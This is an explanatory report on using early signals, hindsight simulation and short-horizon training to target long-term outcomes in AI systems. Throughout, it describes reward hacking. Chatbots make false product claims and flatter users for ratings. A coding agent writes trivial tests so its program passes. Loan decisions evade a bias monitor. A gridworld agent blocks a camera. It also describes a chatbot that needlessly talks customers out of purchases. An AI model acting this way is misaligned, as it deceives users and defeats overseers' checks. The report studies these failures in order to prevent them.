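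Surrogacy can fail when a hidden cause affects both the early signal and the long-term outcome. If supportive parents raise both test scores and later earnings, part of the link between scores and earnings comes from the parents, and a change that raises only the scores won't reproduce that part. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a version of the method for such cases. A permanent software change causes another problem because it keeps affecting users after the early measurements end. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) addresses this by letting the prediction depend on the treatment as well as the early signals, and reports better results than existing methods on two WeChat experiments with over a million users each.

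Athey and colleagues use two data sets, neither of which contains the change, the signals and the outcome together. They prove that such data can never be used to disprove the assumptions, so a developer has to defend the assumptions on other grounds or wait for the outcome.

### Six quarters instead of nine years

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a California program of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. A randomized trial in Riverside assigned 4,405 people to the program and 1,040 to a control group. Over nine years, the program raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. Athey and colleagues built the index without the long-term Riverside results, using employment, earnings and welfare records from 13,725 people in three other California locations. The table compares the index's predictions with those made by assuming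 that the average effect so far will last.

| Quarters of data | Average effect so far, points | Surrogate index, points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 36 | 6.4 | 5.8 |

The program's effect was large at first and then faded, so the six-quarter average is almost twice the true figure. The index corrects for this because people elsewhere who found work early often didn't keep it.

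Athey and colleagues could tell that six quarters of data were enough only because they had all 36. Someone evaluating a new program after three quarters would get an estimate of 4.2 points and have no indication that it was too low. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of indices that records how much early data each kind of program needs.

They also used the full data to test the assumptions. At six quarters, they found no sign that surrogacy failed, but comparability did fail. People in Riverside worked about 1.1 points less over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same early record. The estimate may still have been accurate because a shortfall shared by the treatment and control groups cancels when one average is subtracted from the other.

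The six-quarter data are consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points if surrogacy is not assumed, and from −7.6 to +19.4 points if comparability is not assumed. Both ranges include zero, so the evidence that the program helped at all depends on both assumptions.

Riverside's program urged people to take any job they could find, which directly targeted the early signal, yet the index still worked. This may be partly because early employment is part of the outcome. The first six quarters make up a sixth of the nine-year average, so an early job counts toward the outcome even if the person soon loses it.

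*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared an index built from early data with actual revenue over 18 months. When the index used more than one month of data, its estimate of the average effect was indistinguishable from the one based on actual revenue. The study also used the index to choose whom to target. By contrast, a targeting rule chosen to raise revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing rule.

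### When flattery produces the signal

A chatbot's early signals may have no value of their own. Suppose 60 percent of users who send a heart in their first week are still active later, compared with 40 percent of those who don't. If 10 percent of users send hearts, overall retention is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 40 = 42 percent. If a new version raises that share to 30 percent, predicted retention rises to 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 40 = 46 percent.

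If the new version gets those extra hearts by flattering people, without making them any more likely to stay, retention remains at 42 percent. Of every 100 users, 30 now send hearts. Ten of them have a 60 percent chance of staying and the other 20 have a 40 percent chance, so average retention among heart senders is now 46.7 percent. Surrogacy fails because the relationship between hearts and retention differs between the two versions.

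A larger sample makes the index's wrong estimate look more certain. With 100,000 users per version, the index gives an estimated gain of 4 points with a standard error of 0.035, if the historical rates are exact. A direct measurement of retention would have a standard error of 0.22 points, about six times as large, but it would be centered on the true effect, which is zero. Sigerson and colleagues warn that confidence intervals around a surrogate index can be too narrow because they leave out errors in the assumptions.

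Athey and colleagues suggest using several signals to make such failures less likely. In their example, clicks on informative advertisements predict purchases but clicks on clickbait don't, and adding the time people spend on the seller's site helps separate the two. This should work well for a new advertisement that nobody designed to game the index, but a model trained on the index can learn to raise both signals.

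### Training on "Love" reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Meta chatbot using Love reactions, which people leave by holding a finger on one of Meta AI's messages and choosing a heart. They wanted a signal that was common enough to learn from, clearly positive and correlated with long-term satisfaction.

To check the correlation, they compared users' reactions on their first day with whether those users were active 8 to 14 days later, controlling for factors such as the number of first-day prompts. A 10-percentage-point higher rate of heart reactions was associated with 8 percent higher odds of retention (the number of users who stay divided by the number who leave). The same difference was associated with 5 percent higher odds for thumbs-up and 7 percent lower odds for thumbs-down. From a baseline of 42 percent retention, 8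 percent higher odds would mean 43.9 percent. But cheerful people may be more likely both to send hearts and to come back, so this doesn't show that getting users to send hearts makes them stay.

About one chatbot message in 1,000 receives a heart. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the probability of a heart, using a million responses, a tenth of which had received one. They then used the model to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with their rates of hearts in live tests, though with only ten versions the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99.

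That correlation shows that the reward model can predict hearts, but not that it can predict retention, which Han and colleagues say is much harder to model. None of the ten versions had been trained to earn hearts, so the test also couldn't show how the scores would behave once models were trained to raise them.

In the next experiment, Han and colleagues made predicted hearts a training target. They trained three versions with the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million live prompts.

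| Weight on hearts | Change in live heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The trained versions were more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Safety scores fell slightly. The smaller gain is uncertain. Its 95 percent interval runs from about 1 to 19 percent even if every prompt is independent, and prompts may not be independent because one user can send many of them.

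The rise in goodbyes came from the training data. People often send a heart to close a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model learned to end conversations, and sometimes answered a greeting by saying it had been nice to chat. The most heavily trained version could say goodbye on every turn when a user typed gibberish. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

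Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only at the higher weight, where the goodbyes became repetitive. But the share of responses with "bye" almost tripled even at the lower weight, so the same habit was probably developing there. The researchers suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, which would allow a goodbye at the natural end of a conversation but not in the middle of one.

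They report no effect on retention from the live test, and a test this size probably couldn't have detected one. A 28 percent increase raises the share of messages that receive a heart from 0.1 to 0.128 percent. If the original correlation were entirely causal and applied to this rate, that rise would increase the odds of retention by about 0.02 percent, or roughly 5 additional users retained in every 100,000. The loss of helpfulness could easily outweigh that. As with the thumbs signal in the GPT-4o update, a large improvement in the reaction is weak evidence about later outcomes.

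### Pinterest's downstream rewards

Pinterest uses what people do later in the same session to train the models that recommend Pins, its image and video posts. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*. They first looked for early behavior that preceded lasting activity. Among users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, they predicted who would be active on at least three days in each of the next two. About 4 percent of these users met that threshold.

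Their model was only moderately accurate. Given one user who became active and one who didn't, it ranked the active one higher 65 to 70 percent of the time. But it revealed some misleading signals, such as clicks. Users who clicked on more Pins than usual tended to be more active later, while those who clicked on a larger share than usual of the Pins they saw tended to be less active. Saving Pins and following a chain of related ones predicted more activity by either measure.

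The reward for a recommendation is the discounted return from the valuable actions that follow it in the session. Suppose saves and downloads are each worth 1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the first step after opening the Pin has full weight. If a user saves something two steps after opening a recommended Pin and downloads something four steps after opening it, the reward is 0.9 + 0.9³ ≈ 1.63. The recommendation gets this credit even though the user's first action after opening the Pin had no value. The ranking model learns to predict these rewards and combines those predictions with its predictions of immediate actions. Because the training labels come from the session, they are available within hours, and training doesn't have to wait weeks to see which users return.

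On Pinterest's home page, rewards for later downloads and screenshots increased successful sessions, those with at least one meaningful action, by 0.36 percent and time in the app by 0.10 percent. Wang and colleagues report that the rewards for deeper sessions raised weekly active users by 0.1 percent. A similar reward for notifications raised weekly active users by about 0.11 percent.

The home-page tests lasted three to four weeks, so they measured a real change in return visits but not the effect after six months. Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop said that on social media, changes in ranking can take about a month to reach half their long-term effect on daily active users. If that applies to Pinterest, the eventual gain could be larger than the measured one.

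Wang and colleagues penalized bad recommendations, which they defined as Pins that the user closed within one second and took no valuable action on afterwards. Results on the home page improved at first, but longer measurement showed that retention was falling among less regular users. The penalty also drew activity away from other parts of the site.

For regular users, the chance of a valuable action rose sharply after about one second of viewing. For less regular users, it rose after half a second, so the one-second rule penalized Pins that had a fair chance of being useful to them. After Wang and colleagues cut the limit to half a second for them, a month-long test found positive trends in daily and weekly use for both groups.

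### Whether coming back means a benefit

Retention covers a longer period than a heart reaction does, but it is still a proxy for benefit to the user. An assistant that helps someone find a job in two weeks may lose that user and score worse than one that keeps the user for six months with encouraging but poor advice. People also return to a service out of habit, or because their friends or files are there.

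Sigerson and colleagues say clearly that the platforms want long-term business outcomes, so retention is a sensible target for a company trying to predict its own future. That doesn't establish that users benefit, because even an index that predicted retention perfectly would favor the slower job search.

Retention and benefit to users often move together, since people tend to leave a service that wastes their time. More retention data can't identify the cases where they diverge, which are the ones that matter. A developer could ask former users whether they left because they had what they needed, or test directly whether an assistant helped people reach their goals. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes a related approach that used a Facebook control group to study how advertising affects users' welfare over nine years.

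### Long-running holdouts

A holdout is a randomly chosen group that goes without one change, or all changes, for months or years. Comparing its later outcomes with everyone else's shows whether the surrogate's prediction was correct. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that validating a surrogate requires at least a few long experiments.

The number of users needed depends on the size of the surrogate's error. With about 1,200 users in each group, the missing 4-point gain in the heart example would equal two standard errors. Detecting a relative gain of 0.1 percent, like Pinterest's, would take about 11 million users in each group at the same retention rate. A company can therefore check for large failures with relatively few users, although it still has to wait for the outcome.

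A long experiment measures both the immediate effect of a new version and the effect of what users have learned from months of using it. In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) separated these effects at Google to find out whether showing people more ads made them less willing to click on them. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, their summary, describes two methods.

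The simpler one adds a period at the end in which both groups see the same version. Any remaining difference in behavior comes from what they saw before. This gives no result until the experiment is over, so the second method measures learning as it happens:

1. One group sees the new version every day.
2. Each day, a fresh random sample of people who normally see the old version sees the new one for that day only.
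3. Both groups now see the same version, so a difference in how often they click reflects their different histories.

Suppose the new version shows 10 percent more advertisements and at first earns 10 percent more. After three months, people who have seen it every day click 12 percent less often than the one-day visitors. Revenue is now 1.10 × 0.88 = 0.968 of its original level, a 3.2 percent loss.

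Across ten changes, users' willingness to click moved toward a new level along roughly exponential curves with the same learning rate. An exponential curve that covers half its distance in 30 days covers seven-eighths in 90, so a three-month study can give a reasonable estimate of the final level. Google also used the results to predict long-term effects from short-term measurements. It cut the number of ads on its mobile pages by about 50 percent over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

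Their predictions worked for many changes to the advertising system, but the effects of changes to the page's design were harder to predict. They also had very few examples to learn from, because each one required a study lasting about three months.

Most participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop thought that effects rarely change sign over time. In 95 percent of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. The participants also found it hard to beat the simplest surrogate, the short-term effect on the same outcome. This is consistent with the GAIN results because the participants mostly judged a surrogate by whether it led to the same decision as the long-term outcome. The six-quarter average also succeeds by that standard, because it is correctly positive, though far too large.

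Several of the known cases in which early and long-term effects went in opposite directions involve content quality. Facebook removed signals of clickbait and other low-quality content from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted trashy or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks but up after three months.

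These exceptions matter more for training than their rarity suggests. The Netflix figure comes from changes that employees proposed, while a training algorithm searches for any change that raises the surrogate, including changes that lower quality in ways people don't immediately notice. Companies also tend to stop obviously bad experiments early, which leaves little evidence about how surrogates perform when a change is harmful.

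### When a surrogate needs refitting

Even if nothing games a surrogate, it can go out of date as the product, its users and the changes being tested come to differ from those in the historical data. Sigerson and colleagues report that an index learned from experiments on notifications can be very misleading for changes to ranking, and that even an index for notifications goes out of date as companies try different kinds of notifications. A developer should therefore refit the surrogate for a new type of change, a substantially different group of users or a radical redesign.

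A surrogate can also stop predicting the long-term outcome when a team uses it as a target. One workshop participant described a team that finds that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Day-7 activity rises, but it no longer reflects the interest that used to keep people active until day 60. A holdout would show a gap between predicted and actual results, and a gap too large to be chance is a clear sign that the index needs refitting.

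Refitting the index to new data may not be enough to fix it. In the heart example, users of the flattering version stay 46.7 percent of the time if they send a heart and 40 percent if they don't. An index refitted to those users gives a heart a weight of 6.7 points instead of 20. It therefore predicts that the same rise in hearts will increase retention by 0.2 × 6.7 = 1.3 points, when the true gain is zero. Satisfied users still send more hearts, so hearts remain correlated with staying even though the additional hearts have no effect on it.

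Randomized experiments provide better evidence because they show how retention responds when a change raises hearts. Sigerson and colleagues prefer them for this reason, but warn that chance differences between groups can mislead. A group that happens to contain more enthusiastic users will have both more hearts and higher retention, so the two measured effects can be correlated across experiments even if no change had any effect. The developer can remove this problem by randomly splitting each experiment's users into halves, then measuring the effect on hearts in one half and the effect on retention in the other. The chance errors in the two measurements are then independent.

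A single signal may still predict retention poorly. Suppose clearer answers raise hearts by 5 points and retention by 1, while flattery raises hearts by 20 points and retention by zero. The least-squares line through the origin predicts (5 × 1 + 20 × 0)/(5² + 20²) = 0.012 points of retention per point of hearts. The predicted gain from clearer answers would be only 0.06 points, so the developer would probably reject a real improvement. The index needs another signal that rises with clarity but not with flattery, such as whether users solved the problem they came with.

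Refitting an index for six-month retention always lags behind training, because it can use only data from people whose six months are over. If each refit starts only after a failure, training can exploit the old index for another six months. Starting a new holdout every month would produce new results every month, though each would still come from a model that was six months old.

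## Feedback given after the outcome is known or simulated

A surrogate index predicts a late outcome from early signals. Developers can also use hindsight feedback, which raters give after seeing what happened or what a simulator predicts will happen. In *RLHS* (short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use simulated outcomes to train chatbots that advise shoppers.

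A rating given right after a conversation depends partly on the user's prediction of how things will turn out. A customer who rates a chatbot before his new television arrives is rating the television he expects, and what the chatbot told him shaped that expectation. Training on these ratings rewards the chatbot for raising expectations, which is easier than finding a better television.

### Foresight and hindsight values

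Let s be a possible state of the world, such as "this television has 8K resolution". Let U(s) be what the user gains in that state from the decision he makes after the conversation. The user believes in s with probability b(s), and the simulator assigns it probability p(s). In simplified form, the two values are

foresight value = sum of b(s) × U(s) over all states

hindsight value = sum of p(s) × U(s) over all states

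The chatbot can change b by making false claims. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt so that the chatbot can't change p.

Suppose a customer needs 8K resolution, and the only television in stock doesn't have it. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. The simulator assigns a 20 percent probability to the television having 8K.

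| Chatbot's answer | Customer's belief in 8K | Decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 5% | Leaves | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False | 95% | Buys | 0.90 | −0.60 | −1 |

The false answer scores 0.90 higher than the true one in immediate ratings but 0.60 lower in hindsight ratings. Although the simulator's estimate is wrong by 20 percentage points, training still discourages the lie, as it would with any estimate below 50 percent.

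The same reasoning applies across many products. If the simulator gives the wrong outcome one time in five, regardless of what the chatbot said, its Youden's index J is 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is enough to learn from. A customer who believes every claim gives suitable and unsuitable televisions the same immediate rating, so J is zero for those ratings.

Hindsight also has a window, because the rater sees only the first N steps after the conversation. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max, cutting off the rest changes the difference in value between two policies by at most

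γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 99 at N = 0 and 36 at N = 100. It does not fall below 1, the maximum reward for one step, until N = 458. The result assumes that the rater sees the true outcome for those N steps, so it doesn't cover simulator errors.

### The training procedure

RLHS replaces the immediate rating in RLHF and leaves most of the other steps unchanged:

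1. A simulated customer with one firm requirement asks the chatbot about three products. The chatbot has a table of their features, which the customer can't see.
2. The customer buys one of the products or leaves.
3. A simulator predicts the outcome, such as whether the television meets the requirement.
4. The rater considers the outcome along with the conversation, and chooses between this store's service and another's.
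5. Developers collect many such choices and use them to train the chatbot.

Liang and colleagues tried two main training methods. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) relies on a reward model, as in standard RLHF. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and makes the preferred answers more likely than the rejected ones.

They also varied how much the rater learns. With partial hindsight, a buyer finds out whether his purchase meets the requirement, but not what the other products were like. Oracle hindsight gives the buyer all the outcome information, which real customers rarely have.

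The experiments covered shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Each setting had ten categories, and each option had a price and eight features, which the table listed as present, absent or unspecified. The chatbots were two small Meta models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The larger Llama-3.1-70B served as both rater and simulator in the main experiments, so their training used no human ratings. Each setting supplied 10,000 training comparisons.

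### Results with simulated customers

True utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the purchase did not meet the requirement. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping setting, with satisfaction converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
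|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, partial hindsight, chatbot's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Training on immediate ratings produced almost perfect satisfaction, but the advice was worse than no advice, because customers scored below zero when they could have scored zero by always leaving. PPO did more damage than DPO, perhaps because it keeps generating new answers during training and so has more chances to find claims that please the rater.

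Hindsight feedback made the advice useful on average, but not very good. RLHS averaged 0.18, whereas a perfect adviser would average about 0.70 if the three feature labels were equally likely, because about 70 percent of customers would have at least one suitable option.

Using the chatbot's own model as the simulator reduced utility only from 0.18 to 0.12. This supports the claim that an imperfect simulator can help, although checking a purchase against a list of features requires little simulation. In harder cases, the same error could affect both the chatbot and the simulator. If the model has wrongly learned that a medicine is harmless, it may both recommend the medicine and simulate a healthy patient.

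Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern in the restaurant and course settings. Training on shopping alone also affected unrelated tests. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognize invented information, the model's question-answering accuracy was 57 percent before training, 50 percent after RLHF with immediate ratings and 58 percent after hindsight training. Most of the gap between the two methods comes from RLHF making the model worse. On the hallucination tasks in TrustLLM, another benchmark, the averages were 44, 43 and 50 percent in the same order, so hindsight training improved on the original model there.

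### A study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to test two versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO, one on immediate ratings and the other on partial hindsight. Each person shopped in one of ten scenarios and could ask about the required feature, ask about the price or make a decision. The chatbot's replies were prepared in advance. After deciding, participants rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

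| Measure | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings differ by 0.05 (standard error about 0.14), so a developer using them couldn't tell which chatbot was better. Their hindsight ratings differ by 1.06 (standard error 0.19). Ratings of the RLHF chatbot fell by more than a point once people knew the outcome, while ratings of the RLHS chatbot hardly changed.

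These standard errors and the reported p-value of 4 × 10⁻⁸ for the hindsight ratings treat all 200 people as independent. But people in the same scenario chose among the same prepared replies, so the study is closer to a comparison of ten conversations than its size suggests. Liang and colleagues report that RLHS was consistently better across the scenarios. If it led in all ten, the probability of that happening by chance would be about 1 in 1,000.

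The task was narrow. Each hypothetical purchase depended on one required feature and the price, and the chatbot had all the store's information about both. The study took people about five minutes, so the "long-term" satisfaction in its hypotheses is satisfaction a few minutes later. The study shows that people change their ratings when they discover a false claim, and that training on simulated discoveries can reduce such claims. It provides little evidence about advice whose effects take months to appear.

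A separate check compared the simulated rater with people. In ten scenarios, 30 people each chose the better of two stores, and the simulated rater's choice matched the majority every time. With only ten scenarios, that result is still compatible with a true agreement rate of 74 percent. People also appear to have chosen without seeing an outcome, so the check is better evidence about immediate ratings than about ratings given in hindsight.

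### Simulating the next turns of a conversation

A simulator can also continue the conversation. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, train a model to consider how each reply affects the turns that follow. Their multi-turn-aware reward for a reply m is

MR(m) = average of R(conversation so far + m + simulated future)

Here R scores the whole conversation:

R = task score − min(λ × number of tokens, 1) + judge's score

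The task score compares the final result with a known answer or document. The second term penalizes long conversations, and λ sets how heavily. The last term is a language model's rating of how engaged and interactive the assistant was.

The window size w is the maximum number of simulated turns after the reply, each made up of a user message and the assistant's response. With w = 0, the method scores the conversation only through the end of the reply.

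For example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words but doesn't mention punctuation. One reply contains a program that strips the punctuation, and another asks what the user wants done with it. A judge rating immediate helpfulness prefers the first because it looks more complete. Neither earns a task score yet, since the first program is wrong and the second reply has no finished program. When the simulator continues both conversations for two or three turns, the question leads to a correct program and earns a much higher reward.

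Training used w = 2 and three simulated futures per reply. Scoring one reply could therefore require six simulated user messages and six more assistant responses, compared with none at w = 0 and nine of each at w = 3. Wu and colleagues consider w = 2 a good balance between benefit and computing time, though they don't report how much time each setting used.

*CollabLLM* compares three immediate rewards with windows of one, two and three turns on document editing. Longer windows generally did better, but the benefit was small on the most objective measure, similarity to the target document, where all scores fell between 0.365 and 0.373. The differences in conversation length and interactivity were larger.

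The full method produced bigger gains over models without this training. The table compares the original Llama-3.1-8B, the same model with instructions to ask questions, and the version that Wu and colleagues trained with DPO on fresh conversations.

| Measure | Original | Instructed | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document similarity | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs passing tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
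| Mathematics problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity in mathematics (0–100) | 44 | 46 | 60 |

The test used 200 mathematics problems, so the gain over the instructed model is eight correct answers. The interactivity figure is weaker evidence because training had rewarded the model based on a judge's score for interactivity.

In a study with 201 real people, each participant wrote a document with one of the assistants over at least eight turns. People who used the trained model were 17.6 percent more satisfied and finished 10.4 percent faster than those who used the original. This is good evidence that training with simulated users can help real ones, at least during the conversation. The study didn't measure what happened to the documents afterwards, such as whether a personal statement helped its writer get a job. Scoring later turns can also reinforce multi-step reward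 hacking, because an early reply can earn reward by setting up a later one.

### Where the simulator can be wrong

*CollabLLM* shows how a simulated user's habits can shape the model trained with it. The simulated users were instructed to begin with vague requests, so clarifying questions were usually worthwhile during training. On a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53 percent of ambiguous questions, up from 16 percent, but also on 28 percent of clear questions, up from about 10 percent. Simulated users always have time for another question, and language models playing users tend to be more cooperative than people. One human participant complained that the assistant had asked for information he had already provided.

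In RLHS, the simulator's errors don't depend on what the chatbot says about a product, but they can depend on which product the customer buys, so the chatbot can exploit existing errors by influencing that choice. Suppose a simulator is right about 95 of a shop's 100 televisions and treats the other five as suitable when they aren't. If those five are cheap, training can reward the chatbot for steering every customer toward them. If the chatbot learns to do this, the simulator will be wrong about every sale, even though it is still right about 95 percent of the catalog.

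A developer can look for this problem by following up with a random sample of real buyers who used the latest version of the chatbot. If the simulator predicts that 90 percent will be satisfied but only 70 of 100 sampled buyers are, the gap is more than four standard errors.

Partial hindsight can also miss a better option that the customer didn't choose. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. One suitable model cost $950 and another cost $770. The RLHS chatbot said that only the $950 model met the requirement, and the customer bought it. The purchase passed the outcome check even though he paid $180 more than necessary. Oracle hindsight would have revealed the cheaper model.

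The conversation can also still influence the rater. Knowing the outcome corrects a customer's false expectation about the television, but he may still give a higher rating because the chatbot flattered him.

### When the user does nothing

Someone who takes no action may never learn whether the advice was good. In the human study, participants who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating. A chatbot that wrongly told them nothing was suitable could therefore keep a good rating.

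Suppose customers rate a suitable purchase 1 and an unsuitable one −1, and those who leave without buying give 0.4 because the chatbot seemed honest. If a product has probability q of being suitable, recommending it gets an average rating of 2q − 1. Training favors the recommendation only if 2q − 1 is above 0.4, so q must exceed 70 percent. If the true value of leaving is zero, the correct threshold is 50 percent, so the chatbot will talk people out of purchases that have a 50 to 70 percent chance of being suitable.

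Unlike real life, a simulator can show what would have happened if the customer had bought the product, so the rater could penalize unnecessary caution. This works for a dishwasher with a known list of features but is much harder for a job that somebody decided not to apply for.

### Outcomes that are hard to simulate

Both methods rely on information that the model's words can't change. *RLHS* has a table of product features, and *CollabLLM* has a reference answer. Neither is available when a user asks whether to quit his job. The simulator would have to predict his savings, the job market and his later choices. If the outcome depends on ten predictions, each with an independent 90 percent chance of being right, all ten will be right only about 35 percent of the time.

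Such a simulator could still help if its mistakes don't favor one kind of advice. But if it was trained on success stories, it may overestimate how often people do well after quitting, and a chatbot trained on its predictions would learn to encourage quitting. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that multi-stage processes may need more elaborate simulation. They also note that people can value the same outcome differently, and suggest fitting the simulation to each user.

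The alternative to simulating an outcome is to wait for the real one. A 2024 workshop version of *RLHS* emphasized delaying human feedback, and the later paper developed simulation more fully. Liang and colleagues' July 2026 conference version covers the same three advice settings, so it doesn't extend the method to slower outcomes. Other developers can rerun the conversation-based approach using nano-verl's *Recipe*, a public guide to training with *CollabLLM*. They can set the number of simulated turns and the weight on each part of the reward.

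*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) relies on real experience rather than simulation. It criticizes RLHF for collecting judgments during the interaction, before people have acted on the answer, and proposes using people's reflections in context and behavioral data collected in ways that protect their privacy. Using real outcomes avoids the simulator's errors but brings back the long wait and the missing answers.

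## Short-horizon training with long-sighted approval

Training on real outcomes can also teach an agent to change how people measure them. Suppose an agent's first action determines which test it takes later. If training credits that action with the agent's score on the test, the agent learns to pick an easy test.

Farquhar and colleagues see this as a reason to keep the optimization horizon short. They divide reward hacking into two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward on its own, as when a chatbot flatters a user. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent must take at least two steps to earn the high reward. For example, an agent that picks an easy test earns nothing until it takes the test.

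Multi-step hacks are usually harder to catch because there are far more sequences of actions than single actions, and each step may look harmless. Early steps can also weaken the checks on later ones, or lead to situations that no human has seen before, where an overseer may have little besides the reward to judge by.

Their method is called MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. It combines one-step credit with an overseer's forecast.

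### Two training objectives

In state s, ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action a with the highest value of

r(s, a) + expected sum of all later rewards

MONA favors the action with the highest value of

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the non-myopic approval, which the overseer gives before seeing any result. The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose individual steps look useful to the overseer.

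A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response it could react to. A whole program written in one message is therefore a single step.

Farquhar and colleagues support the method with a theorem about incentives. They draw a diagram with arrows from each action to the states and rewards it affects. The agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that training counts for the action. In ordinary training, such paths run through every later state and reward. In MONA, they end at the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. The action still changes the future, but the agent gains nothing by preparing a favorable evaluation for later, although it can still gain by misleading the overseer now.

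A low discount factor gives weaker protection than MONA, which counts later rewards as zero. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 1,000 that arrives ten steps later still adds about 1 to the return, which may be enough to justify a hack.

### An agent that writes its own tests

The main experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on short Python problems. In the first step, the model wrote ten tests for a problem. A second copy of Gemini graded the tests for validity and correctness, but was not told to assess how well they covered the problem. In the second step, the model wrote a program and earned a reward based on the share of its own tests that the program passed.

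The researchers trained the model with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA, using ten random seeds for each. Both methods received the same rewards at the same steps, but only ordinary training passed the program's reward back to the tests.

The agent trained the ordinary way earned a higher measured reward than the MONA agent but did worse on high-quality tests that the model never saw. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. On a problem that required sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its program returned the input unchanged. The MONA agent's program for the same problem called Python's sorting function.

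Invented grades show how the two methods can disagree. The experiment gave test-writing one-tenth of the weight of the program's reward.

| Tests | Grade | Share the program passes | Ordinary total | MONA's reward for the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.95 | 70% | 0.795 | 0.095 |
| Easy | 0.90 | 100% | 1.090 | 0.090 |

Ordinary training favors the easy tests by 0.295, and MONA favors the thorough ones by 0.005. With this weight, ordinary training would favor the easy tests even if the grader gave them zero. A developer would have to notice the problem and then multiply the weight by more than 60 to make ordinary training favor the thorough tests.

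The penalty on program length added to the incentive. It subtracted 0.002 for each character, or between 0.2 and 1.0 for typical programs. If easy tests allow a program to be 100 characters shorter, the penalty falls by 0.2, which is twice the maximum that the tests' quality grade could contribute.

If the two sets of tests received the same grade, MONA training would not favor either. David Lindner, a co-author of the paper, said in an interview that the grader probably had some bias toward comprehensive tests despite its instructions, and that the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone (Filan, 2025). He considers the bias realistic, since a human reviewer would also find ten identical tests odd. MONA's success here therefore depended partly on a grader that graded the first step of the hack slightly lower, though the same grader did not prevent the hack under ordinary training.

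The researchers had also told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was already too good at these problems for training to improve it. They acknowledge this may have affected what the model explored.

In a second experiment with Gemini, ordinary training produced loan decisions that depended on applicants' nationality despite a monitor meant to discourage this, while MONA's decisions did not. Farquhar and colleagues also built an auction task, but ordinary training did not converge on the collusion they expected, so they could not use the task to compare the methods. The published tasks show that MONA can prevent multi-step hacks, but not how often ordinary training produces them.

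### Looking further ahead in a gridworld

The researchers varied the optimization horizon directly in a small simulated world. An agent on a 4-by-4 grid earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole.

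Suppose the intended solution takes 6 steps and the hack takes 16. The intended solution earns 1 − 0.06 = 0.94, and the hack earns 2 − 0.16 = 1.84. Without approval, an agent that looks 5 steps ahead sees no reward. One that looks 6 to 15 steps ahead finds the intended solution, and one that looks 16 steps ahead finds the hack.

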